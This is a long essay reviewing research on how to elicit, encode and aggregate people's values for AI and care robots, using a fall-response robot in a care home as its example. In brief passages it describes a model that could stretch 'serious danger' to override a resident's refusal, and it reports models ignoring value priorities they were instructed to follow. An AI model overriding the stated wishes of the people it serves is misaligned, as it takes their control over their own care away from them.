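It helps to give a model that extracts values strict instructions about what counts as evidence, and a rule to record only explicitly stated values would suit care records. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract values from 308,210 conversations with the chatbot Claude. To protect people's privacy, the model recorded only the human values that users had stated explicitly. If someone planning a family reunion wrote that it should strengthen family bonds, the model recorded "family bonds", but it did not infer a concern for poorer relatives from a remark about prices. It found no stated human value in 55 per cent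 of the conversations. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8 per cent of the time, but this figure does not measure how many values the model missed.

Few studies of this kind seem to focus on care. In *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026), researchers used a model to extract information from design workshops on rehabilitation technology, but not to find themes. They could check each extracted item against the participants' own words. For two of the five groups, they compared the model's results with an independent human analysis, and the findings largely overlapped. They had to remove identifying details from the transcripts by hand before giving them to the model, as would anyone working with residents' interviews.

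### Twenty people look at a portrait of their values

Editing a values card protects people only if they notice its errors. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied how people judge a model that extracts their values from casual chat, speaks in their place and explains its conclusions. Its 20 participants were in their twenties and were recruited through personal and professional networks, so the results may not apply to older people in care.

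Participants chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot instructed to act as a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it 159 messages on average. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, rating how well each item described them on a six-point scale. In a long interview, they then examined what models had produced from their chats: a map of the topics they had discussed, answers written in their voice to five personal and moral questions, and a chart of their values with a reason for every questionnaire item.

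The imitations were fairly convincing. On a scale from "not like me at all" (0 per cent) to "very much like me" (100 per cent), answers based on the chats averaged 77 per cent, against 35 per cent for answers designed to be the person's opposite. But answers based only on the questionnaire averaged 73 per cent, so a month of conversation added little to a survey that takes about 20 minutes.

The model's questionnaire answers were less impressive. They matched the participant's exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. Always answering 4 would come within one point half the time, even if people's answers were spread evenly across the scale. Three quarters of the participants preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the model's. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

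One doctoral student had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 for him, with an explanation written in his voice that he doesn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in the chats, but he agreed with the explanation when he read it. A model in a care home could make the same mistake about a resident who never mentions privacy because staff have always knocked. If it then produced a kind, fluent explanation that she is relaxed about who comes in, she might well agree, particularly if she depends on the people who installed it.

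Another participant had a good reason to change her mind, because she saw from the model's reasons that she had misread some of the questions. Yun and colleagues note that they measured perceived agreement, so they can't tell how often an explanation corrected people and how often it led them to give up a view they held. Giving some participants equally fluent reasons for deliberately wrong scores would help to distinguish the two. Yun and colleagues recommend making explanations harder to accept passively, by showing the chat lines behind a claim, how uncertain it is and the reasons against it, and by asking users for their own view first.

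### What a written principle leaves open

Once people agree on a principle, a developer can put it in the model's prompt or train the model on it. The model processes a principle in the prompt together with the description of the situation each time it responds. Staff can change the principle in a minute, but this doesn't change the model itself or any tendencies it acquired in training.

In constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a short list of principles they have written, called a constitution. A model with the constitution in its prompt compares possible answers and marks which one fits better. Developers use many such comparisons to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Klingefjord and colleagues object that a constitution doesn't specify which principle takes priority in which situation, and that it is hard to tell afterwards which principle led to a particular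 answer. They also object that some principles give almost no guidance, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which came from a public consultation. They would instead look up the highest-ranked values card for the context and rate each answer against the card's list.

A principle for the fall robot might be: "After a fall, ask the resident before you contact anyone, and respect her answer unless she is in serious danger." It sounds clear, but the model still has a good deal to settle:

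| Words in the principle | What the model must decide |
|---|---|
| "ask the resident" | Whether a groan is an answer, and how long to wait for one |
| "anyone" | Whether this includes the carer down the corridor |
| "respect her answer" | Whether it may explain the risks first, and how often |
| "serious danger" | Whether a painful hip counts, or only something like unconsciousness |

With SLEEC rules, the designer would have had to answer most of these questions beforehand. A written principle is more flexible. If the woman replies "Where am I?", a capable model would probably recognise confusion, while ALMI's fall rule would treat it as a refusal. The designer can also add what she has since explained, such as "By 'anyone' she means people outside the home." But a model that tends to put safety first can still interpret "serious danger" so broadly that her refusal almost never counts.

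### Priorities inferred from clinical choices

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test that measures such tendencies from the choices models make. A language model drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of them and rejected 60. Each of the remaining 50 describes a patient and two defensible recommendations, such as holding someone in a psychiatric emergency against their will or letting them go. Each option has labels for whether it promotes, violates or doesn't affect autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

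Twelve models answered every case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once. Nobody saw the labels. The researchers then looked for the four weights that best explained each model's choices, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Here p is the proportion of answers that favour the first option. Each Δ is the difference between the two options' scores on one value, where "promotes" scores 1, "neutral" 0 and "violates" −1. Finally, they converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

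The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases. The physicians disagreed with one another much more, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. Autonomy had a 43.7 per cent share in the physicians' pooled choices. Eight models were within the normal range of variation among the physicians, but GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro were not, with autonomy shares between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent.

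The shares exaggerate the difference in behaviour. Suppose one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes a different value, and the three values other than autonomy have equal shares. Reversing the researchers' conversion shows that a share of 43.7 per cent then means choosing autonomy about 56 per cent of the time, and a share of 6.1 per cent about 39 per cent of the time. That gap would still matter to many patients, but the group with the lower share is far from ignoring autonomy.

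The results also depend on the labels. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on 59 per cent of the labels on average. With the new labels, the models ranked in roughly the same order by distance from the physicians, but only six of the twelve kept the same top value. The test is therefore better at finding a model that differs from a group of doctors than at identifying the model's top value. The cases state what the patient or a surrogate wants, but no patients made the choices, so the test measures agreement only with doctors.

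A manager who read only the models' explanations could easily miss this. The explanations usually discussed values on both sides before recommending one option, even when the model recommended the same option every time. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether instructions can change a model's priorities.

### Household robots told what to put first

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called RobotValues. It has 8,707 household scenes, each with an artificial image from the robot's point of view, some background and several possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying. The robot can mop up the water for safety or try to comfort her.

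Language models wrote the scenes, the actions and the first-person reactions of the people in each scene. A model then used these reactions to name the value that each action served. No resident, relative or carer took part, although Han and colleagues describe the values as grounded in stakeholders. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic quality control, and one spent about 30 hours looking through the images. The labels are therefore based on models' predictions of what people would say about a robot, and real people may say something different.

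The researchers tested ten models that process both images and text, most of them small enough to run on a robot. Without instructions about which value to prioritise, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that matched the action they already preferred, they chose correctly 65 to 80 per cent of the time. When the value conflicted with their preference, they chose correctly only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. Misunderstanding explains only part of this failure, because the models did little better when they correctly identified which value an action served.

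A care home that wrote "put her privacy first" in such a robot's prompt might find that it behaved much as before. Larger models may follow instructions better, but the study didn't include the largest ones. Training worked better than prompting. After the researchers trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its accuracy in conflicting cases on new scenes rose from 18 to 78 per cent. But the new scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, and on a separate test of following values the trained model improved only from 48 to 53.5 per cent. Most care homes could edit a prompt themselves but would depend on the supplier to retrain a model.

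### What a home can read and what it can check

A written principle is the easiest of the three forms for a resident to read and correct. She can object to "serious danger" without learning a notation, while a safety weight of 0.55 means nothing to her unless somebody explains the scales. But the principle tells her less than she might think, because it doesn't specify how the model will interpret "serious danger". A SLEEC rule is harder to read but specifies more of what the robot will do.

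Principles also apply to the widest range of situations. A rule applies only when its trigger occurs, and a weighted sum needs a score for every action. A language model can apply a principle to any situation described to it, such as the resident who is only stretching on the floor.

The drawback is that nobody can prove much about how the model will behave, whereas software can prove how a set of rules will behave. Anyone can recalculate a weighted sum, but people usually check a principle by trying it on many cases. If a model handles 300 varied falls without a mistake, its true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, since a model that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate applies only to that version of the model and to falls like those in the test.

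It therefore makes sense to keep a few hard limits as rules, such as alerting the carer when a resident doesn't respond at all, and to use a principle for the conversation. VALUEPRISM compares models with doctors and RobotValues compares them with invented households, so neither can show whether a system does what a particular resident asked for. To test this, staff at a home could describe 30 different falls to the woman, record what she would want in each, keep her answers out of the prompt, and see how often the robot's choice agrees with hers.

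## Whether stated values are stable and match people's choices

Comparing a robot's choices with the woman's own answers about 30 imagined falls makes sense only if she would answer much the same way next month. Anyone who writes her wishes into rules, weights or a prompt assumes this too, and also assumes that the values she states guide her choices and that a fairly simple model can represent those values. In health care, the most detailed tests of these assumptions come from research on kidney transplants, where several patients may need the same kidney.

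### The same patients, day after day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of an online panel which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Researchers often use such choices to teach AI systems moral priorities, and this seems to be the first study to check whether people repeat them. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of patients, who differed in details such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependants they had. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another.

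Response stability is how often a person gives their most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable. When almost everyone agreed about a pair of patients, stability was about 99 per cent. According to the paper's summary, people departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on controversial pairs, but the figures for individual pairs range only from 10 to 14 per cent. Only five of the 52 people in the larger experiment never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

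Two answers from the same person differ more often than these percentages suggest. If a person gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, two of their answers will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A researcher who asks only once will get the less usual answer about one time in seven, and can't tell when this has happened.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the larger experiment, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each detail, and found that answers varied more when the two patients' totals were close.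 Some participants may have been indifferent between the two, in which case choosing differently on different days isn't inconsistent. But close calls give software the most information about where a person draws the line, and they are also where answers are least reliable.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs, only about six points more than models of two different people, which agreed on 73.4 per cent. Some of the disagreement between two models of the same person arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. When the researchers simulated people who always followed the same fixed rules, models trained on different sessions still agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs. Real inconsistency therefore accounts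 for perhaps nine of the 20 points of disagreement between two models of the same person, or fewer if the simulated people's simple rules were easier to learn than a real person's judgement.

### Changing an answer and changing one's approach

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart on average. Depending on the pair of patients, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

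The researchers also measured model stability, which is how far models trained on different sessions of the same person make the same predictions, after allowing for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of the pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the result is 0.6; if they always agree, it is 1. Unlike the earlier study's use of invented people, this formula doesn't allow for how little a model can learn from 60 answers, so it probably makes people look less stable than they are. Model stability was lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

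The researchers divided participants at the median of each measure:

| | Steadier model | Less steady model |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people, who used few details and relied increasingly on the most important one | 49 people, who used more details at first and then also narrowed down |
| **Less steady answers** | 55 people, who used many details in much the same way throughout | 153 people, who used many details and kept changing how much each one mattered |

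Because of the median split, "less steady" means only less steady than about half the participants. Even so, a neural network trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were less steady on both measures than for the 147 who were steadier on both. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse than the neural network for every group.

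Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts it will be wrong the other 20 per cent. But in three of four tests, errors for the 153 people increased as they answered more questions after the model was trained. Random variation alone would make a model about as inaccurate the next day as in the next week, so these people may have been changing their approach or getting tired of the survey.

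### What people report and what their choices show

Participants who completed all five sessions also scored how much each detail had influenced them, ranked the details, and could describe their strategy in their own words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each detail's importance in a model of the person's choices. Judging by the researchers' explanation, the scores matched the choices least well among people with the steadiest answers. These people relied on a few details but reported that more details mattered. The rankings and written descriptions showed no reliable difference between people with steadier and less steady answers.

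This is modest evidence, since the difference in scores was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), but it suggests that someone who always gives the same answer can still describe her reasons inaccurately. However, a mismatch between what people report and what they choose doesn't prove that the report is wrong. A participant may sincerely think that a patient's criminal record matters, even if another factor decides almost every choice. In care, choices can be more misleading than stated values. A resident who says she values privacy may let a carer in every time because she has no other way to get to the toilet.

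One way to use both kinds of evidence is to ask people to explain each choice. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues tested this on a survey about energy policy in a Dutch municipality in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024). The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. The researchers wanted to rank how important five values were to each person: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

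The ranking based on choices alone gave each value all the points a person had given to the policies it was relevant to. A value counted as relevant to a policy if it appeared in at least 20 of the written reasons for that policy. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it received 100 points from every participant and ranked first or joint first for all of them, whatever they had chosen.

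Written reasons can correct this. Suppose a woman's choices give cost-effectiveness 100 points and cooperation 80, but she explains a policy on which she spent 30 points only in terms of cooperation. One of the methods then subtracts those 30 points from cost-effectiveness, which leaves it with 70 and puts cooperation first. This relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding. If a value influenced her decision, she should mention it in her explanation.

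This method could rank a value too low because people leave out what they take for granted. A resident may never mention privacy, for example, because staff have always knocked. In the energy survey, Liscio and colleagues found that resolving conflicts in favour of the written reasons made the estimates agree better with human evaluators, but this doesn't show that participants would recognise the rankings as their own.

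They also propose asking people directly when their choices and reasons disagree, starting with those for whom the disagreement is largest. In their test, this order worked about as well as standard ways of deciding whom to ask, but the software looked up existing labels for people's reasons instead of asking them follow-up questions. A care home with 30 residents has little need for such an order, because staff can tell each resident where her choices and reasons seem to disagree and ask whether they have misunderstood her.

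### Judgements that a weighted sum can't represent

Even a settled and accurately reported judgement may not fit the model. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each participant considered three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, because people had often changed their minds about them.

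Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other judgements that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, one thought it mattered whether a patient had children to look after, but not whether there were one or two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. A weighted sum would add as much for the second child as for the first. An engineer who knows that this person thinks that way can fix this by replacing the number of children with a yes or no. Other participants weighed a detail differently depending on the rest of the case. Two counted dependent children only if the children or the patient were young.

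Some judgements are harder to repair. One participant put years of life first and considered dependants only if the patients' years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than five years, and apply the rule to three invented patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

The rule ranks B above A, because their years are close and B has a dependant, and it ranks C above B for the same reason. But it ranks A above C, because eight years is a large difference. No system of scores can reproduce these choices, since B would have to score more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. Someone who followed this rule would give the same three answers every time, so her response stability would be perfect. She might want to change the rule if somebody showed her that the rankings form a circle, but a survey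 that only repeated the pairs would never reveal this.

Many participants said that assigning weights to details came closest to what they had done. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, they could say only which details mattered more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weights, but warn that covering every situation might take too many rules to manage.

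In the interviews, people also worked out their views as they spoke. Four participants changed their minds about whether a detail was relevant. One said working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information might change their decision. These counts come from a small group facing deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how common such doubts are.

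Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 urged caution, and many wanted a person to make the final decision. They worried about errors, bias and a lack of empathy. One objected that AI systems "don't have my thought process", so even a system that predicted her choices perfectly wouldn't satisfy her if it reached them in a way she rejected.

### From choosing between strangers to one's own care

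The percentages from these studies don't apply directly to care homes. The participants were lay people judging imaginary strangers, and their choices had no real consequences. Only about 16 per cent of the people in the larger kidney survey were over 50. The researchers also deliberately made some of the repeated pairs difficult, and they followed people for days rather than months.

A resident's answers about her own care might be more stable than a lay person's, because she knows what it is like to wait for a carer or have one walk in on her. They might also be less stable, because pain, medicine or a bad night can affect them. Experience seems to change what people want. *A systematic review to identify the use of stated preference research*, which covers care for older adults, describes a Japanese study in which people who had cared for someone placed more value on residents choosing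 their own daily schedule and meals. That is a reason not to rely on lay people's answers, even if they are stable.

The closest evidence comes from *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, which followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At the start, 82 people rated the importance of six preferences, and 64 did so at each of two later points. Of those compared, 86 per cent gave a stable rating throughout for remaining independent. The figure was at least 80 per cent for four other preferences, including being comfortable and staying out of hospital, but only 61 per cent for extending life.

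People's answers are more likely to stay the same when nearly everyone agrees. Each time they were asked, around 82 per cent of participants called independence important. If they had answered at random in that proportion, about 56 per cent would still have given the same answer all three times (0.82³ + 0.18³). In fact, 86 per cent did, so most people seemed to have a settled view that independence mattered to them.

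But a fall robot needs more than that view. It has to act when independence conflicts with something else, and separate ratings for each preference don't determine which should give way. The kidney studies suggest that people's answers vary most in close choices like these. This plausibly holds for residents too, because a small change in mood or attention can decide between any two options that seem about equally good. A resident's instructions to the robot could therefore change even if her values are stable.

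### What to do when an answer changes

A changed answer can mean that one of the answers was noise, that the person has reconsidered, or that her values have changed. It is often impossible to tell which from choices alone. In the kidney survey, people who came to rely on fewer details may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a system should probably ignore the simplification in the first case and follow it in the second.

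Noise is variation without a reason, and repeating the question reduces its effect. If a resident gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers will match it about 95 per cent of the time, if the answers are independent. She might remember what she said an hour ago, so it's better to wait a few days and describe the case a little differently. Repeating questions is practical for at least some people in care. Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany*, collected answers about everyday preferences from 48 older people, and from 41 two weeks later. Repetition won't produce a clear answer from someone who is torn. Staff could instead ask her which mistake she would rather the robot made, fetching a carer she didn't want or leaving her without one she needed.

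When people change their answer after reflection, they usually have a reason, like the participant's thought about working hours. The new answer then tends to last, so averaging it with the old one would make no sense. If a resident is still forming a view, staff should talk through several cases with her before recording anything as an instruction. But the person leading the conversation can push her towards an answer, so someone else could return a week later and ask her to explain her decision in her own words.

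When a person's values really change, the system should be revised. After a month in hospital, a woman who used to put independence first may care more about having someone nearby, and her old instruction is then out of date even if she gave it consistently for years. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. For a care home, this means dating each instruction and reviewing it after a fall, a hospital stay or a new diagnosis, and whenever the resident asks.

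Letting the robot make these revisions by itself would be risky. Some learning methods give more weight to recent choices, which suits a person whose values have changed but makes the system follow the passing moods of someone whose values haven't. Methods designed to resist noisy answers can instead treat a real change as a mistake. To choose between these methods, an engineer has to know why the answers differ, and usually only the resident can tell her.

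Suppose the woman has said on three calm afternoons that she would want the carer if her hip hurt, but now she has fallen, her hip hurts, and she says no. The robot can't wait a few days to ask again, and it has no reliable way to tell fear from a change of mind. Staff can prepare by asking her in advance which answer should count if the two disagree, and they should ask more than once.

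## Who is asked, and what their answers can justify

Suppose the woman gives the same answers every month and the robot follows them. The home still has 29 other residents, and it will probably buy one system for all of them. When a new resident's son asks why a machine may question his mother on the floor before a carer comes, the manager might reply that residents, relatives and staff helped to design it. That reply relies on an argument like this:

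1. The people whom the designers asked represent the people whom the system affects.
2. The designers can combine their views fairly.
3. What these people value is what the system ought to serve.
4. What they said shaped what the designers built.
5. Therefore the home is justified in using the system, even with residents whom nobody asked.

Someone who rejects the argument can still want designers to ask residents, because they notice problems that designers miss. But the manager would then need to give the son a different answer.

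### Whether those asked represent those affected

In many studies, staff outnumber the people they care for. The Swiss nursing-home study included 13 caregivers and therapists and five residents, and the Korean study of the bathroom-camera dilemma included no older people. This imbalance matters most when someone counts how often a value came up.

Studies of finished robots tend to have the opposite imbalance. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies in which people used social robots in their own homes. Thirty-seven focused on people aged 50 or over, and only seven of those also included carers. More than two-thirds of the 39 studies lacked data such as participants' ethnicity, income, education and experience with technology, so readers can't check who was missing. Some people were left out of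 studies because the robot couldn't move around their homes. Small and two-storey houses, carpets, cables and doorsteps all caused problems.

Older participants sometimes talk about other people's needs instead of their own. In 11 of the studies, some said the robot would suit somebody else, such as a person who was older, lonelier or more isolated. An 80-year-old who says this is guessing about other people, and may know no more about them than the designer does.

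Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, argues that academic writing on the subject usually discusses the autonomy of people who receive care and overlooks that of their carers. Staff can make up most of a study's participants and still have little say over their own work, so their numbers do not show that they have too much influence.

Better sampling would solve only part of the problem. A representative may resemble the people she speaks for, or they may have chosen her to speak for them. Five residents picked at random would resemble the other 25 to some extent, but those 25 haven't agreed to be bound by what the five say. An elected residents' council has that agreement, though its members may be the fittest and most talkative residents. A home could interview a varied group to find out what matters to them, then let the council vote on whether to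 adopt the system.

People with advanced dementia usually can't take part in either, so surrogates speak for them. Medical ethics has two standards for how a surrogate should decide. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate decides as the person would have decided, based on their past wishes. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate decides what would be good for the person now. These can differ, for example if a man who always hated fuss has become calmer when someone sits with him. Under both standards, a surrogate has authority only over decisions about the person they represent, so a daughter who may refuse a bed sensor for her father can't approve one for everybody with dementia in the home.

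Surrogates also have interests of their own. Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*, quote a woman who would find it a great relief to locate her grandmother after a fall in the forest, though she also thought this very intrusive. The relief would be the granddaughter's, whatever her grandmother felt about the device. An interviewer can ask the granddaughter first what her grandmother would say and then what she herself wants, and record the answers separately.

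The same project asked people about Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch. One nursing-home resident thought it might amuse a child but rejected it for an adult. A professional carer had seen a programme in which people with dementia met Paro, and thought it was great. Neither was describing their own experience of dementia, so a designer would also need to know how particular people with dementia behave with the seal.

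### A group that general samples miss

*Older LGBTQ+ and blockchain in healthcare* (Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) reports that researchers in healthcare and technology design have rarely surveyed LGBTQ+ older adults. *Value sensitive design of social robots* draws on 33 interviews about social robots and loneliness among LGBT+ older adults. A related study, *Value sensing robots*, identifies three values that matter to this group in relation to care robots: connection with the LGBTIQ+ community, social connectedness, and no special attention in care.

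Social connectedness comes up in general samples too. The other two are less familiar, and neither is among the 22 values from the Swiss nursing home. The wish for no special attention, which presumably means being treated like everyone else, conflicts with individuality, which came up often there. Swiss participants who talked about individuality liked the idea of a robot that used a resident's life story in small talk. But if a man has told one carer that he is gay and has told none of the other residents, a robot that asks about his late partner in the dining room could do him serious harm.

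A study of one group can't show that its values are unique to that group, and many residents may dislike special attention. Interviews are also unlikely to reach people who have kept their identity private for decades. A care home can't safely ask residents whether they are LGBT+, but it can let every resident decide which parts of their life the robot may mention, and to whom. This would protect residents who keep their identity private without making them explain themselves.

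Other differences in people's lives can matter in the same way. *Designing Ethical Health Technology with and for Older Adults*, a study of voice assistants at home, weighs the benefit of a doctor knowing about drug use against the risk of that information leaking. Berridge (2024), in *Cultural Contexts and Beyond*, points to past trauma and to cultural conflict between generations of a family. A general sample might include one person with such a history or none, and anyone it did include might not mention it to a stranger.

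### Three groups and three rankings

Even when everybody takes part, their views may not add up to one answer. Suppose each group in the home agrees on a ranking:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Autonomy | Safety | Privacy |
| Staff | Safety | Privacy | Autonomy |
| Relatives | Privacy | Autonomy | Safety |

If each group has one vote on each pair of values, autonomy beats safety by two to one, because residents and relatives both rank it higher. Safety beats privacy with the votes of residents and staff, and privacy beats autonomy with the votes of staff and relatives. Every value therefore loses to one of the others even though each group's own ranking is consistent, a result called Condorcet's paradox.

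The manager could still get a result by holding two votes, the first between two of the values and the second between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between autonomy and safety, autonomy wins and then loses to privacy. Starting with safety and privacy makes autonomy the final winner, and starting with privacy and autonomy makes safety the final winner. The value left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome. Awarding two points for first place and one for second would not produce a winner, because each value would get three points.

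The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can do all of the following: produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings, follow every preference people all share, rank each pair only by how people rank that pair, and avoid letting one voter decide everything. Anyone who claims to have combined people's views fairly has to say which of these conditions their method fails to meet.

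A home could let residents veto any ranking that places another value above autonomy. The result that ranked privacy above autonomy would then not count, leaving autonomy first, safety second and privacy third. That is the residents' own order, so this veto amounts to letting them decide alone. A narrower veto would let each resident refuse a particular device in her own room, while staff and relatives could still influence the choice among the remaining devices. This is easier to defend, but it works badly in a shared room, where one woman's refusal may leave her neighbour without a sensor she wanted.

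Weighting the groups by what they have at stake also seems fair. The woman on the floor may have a broken hip, while her son may lose a night's sleep. But under majority voting, the weights change the result only if one group has at least half the total. Autonomy beats safety unless that group is staff, safety beats privacy unless it is relatives, and privacy beats autonomy unless it is residents. The cycle therefore remains if residents have 49 per cent of the weight, staff 26 and relatives 25. If residents have 51 per cent, their full ranking wins and the other groups' votes have no effect.

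Point scores change more gradually with the weights. If residents get 40 per cent and the other groups 30 per cent each, autonomy scores 1.1, safety 1.0 and privacy 0.9. This scoring assumes that the step from first to second place is as large as the step from second to third, but nobody asked the groups whether it is.

Deliberation can break the cycle if people change their minds. Suppose relatives hear about a resident who lay undiscovered all night, and they move safety up to second place, below privacy. Safety now beats both other values, and privacy still beats autonomy. The group's ranking now matches the staff's, with the residents' first choice at the bottom. Nobody was coerced, and the relatives may have had a good reason to reconsider. But one story was enough to decide the outcome, so it matters who chooses the stories and whether residents can speak freely in front of staff.

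### Agreeing on what to do

The table also simplifies each group by giving it a single ranking. Felber and colleagues describe a project that included 60 interviews with older people, professional carers and relatives. It found conflicting values between groups, within groups and within individuals. A single ranking for staff would therefore have to come from some method of combining their individual views.

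Felber and colleagues take up a suggestion from value sensitive design that people can agree on an action without agreeing on the value behind it. One carer complained about the time spent measuring blood sugar, blood pressure and weight. An older person living at home worried that a machine would take over such tasks, because "those are the few contacts you still have with a human being". Felber and colleagues suggest automating the measurements and using the time saved for something like exercising together. Both could accept this, provided that the care home does use the time this way.

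If no such agreement is possible, Felber and colleagues recommend what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls voluntarist reasons. People create these by committing to a consideration when their existing reasons don't settle the matter. Felber and colleagues' examples include how practical an option is, how easily people can reverse it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. These are sensible considerations, but they look more like ordinary reasons, which count whether or not anyone commits to them. They also give the example of accepting a pill-sorting machine because carers are scarce, though a resident might object that the scarcity also results from someone's decision.

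When people commit to different reasons, Felber and colleagues think it reasonable to give older people precedence, as the main intended users. They also want designers to explain their decisions, monitor the results and revise the design if necessary. Giving residents precedence is defensible, but in the voting example it works only if their views outweigh everyone else's combined. A home that takes this approach should admit that the residents are deciding, rather than present the result as a balance between three groups.

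Many decisions don't need a common ranking. Felber and colleagues imagine a company where some future users find a cheerful robot childish and others would find a less cheerful one rude. The company could let each user choose the robot's personality, although this would probably make it more expensive and complicated. The fall robot can likewise wait longer for one resident than for another. The home needs a single answer only for what residents share, such as corridor sensors and the number of carers on duty at night.

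### From what people value to what is right

Even if all 30 residents preferred carers of their own race, the software that plans the shifts shouldn't accommodate that preference, as van de Poel's point about discrimination implies. A survey of what people value doesn't establish what is right. Noëmi Manders-Huits raised this objection to value sensitive design in 2011, and Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later argued that the method needs an ethical commitment of its own. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* summarises the criticism as being that value sensitive design can't distinguish morally relevant values from mere preferences. *Value sensing robots* similarly criticises the method for lacking an account of good care.

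A defender can repair the inference by adding the premise that people are entitled to have their own values guide what happens to their bodies and in their rooms. This is a moral claim that no survey can establish, though few people in care would reject it. It supports a woman who doesn't want her son phoned, but gives little support to a son who wants to know who visits her, and none to residents who want to choose carers by race. So the critics are right that the method needs an ethical commitment, but that commitment can be smaller than a complete moral theory.

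Felber and colleagues doubt that choosing an ethical theory would help, because the choice can be as arbitrary as choosing one value over another, and a designer who uses a theory to settle conflicts may overrule the older people whose values she set out to discover. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* combines care values with values specific to AI and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, so that a design depends less on what a few users happened to say. But the goals record what governments agreed to value, so the step from "people value this" to "this is right" still needs to be justified.

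*Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* claims that older user-driven and participatory methods can't deal with the new ethical questions robots raise, and it makes the theory of value central to the whole design process. This could correct a design that is popular but wrong, but it also gives more power to whoever applies the theory, and residents could reasonably ask who chose that person.

### What different theories bring to mind

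Ethical theories may be more useful for discovering values than for deciding between them. In the experiment reported in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, 71 master's students in information systems, about 24 years old on average, examined one of three products: a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a real telemedicine platform. After introductory lessons on three theories, they answered a question based on each, working in pairs on the telemedicine platform and alone on the others. They produced 1,471 ideas, and two coders linked 1,264 of them to values or virtues:

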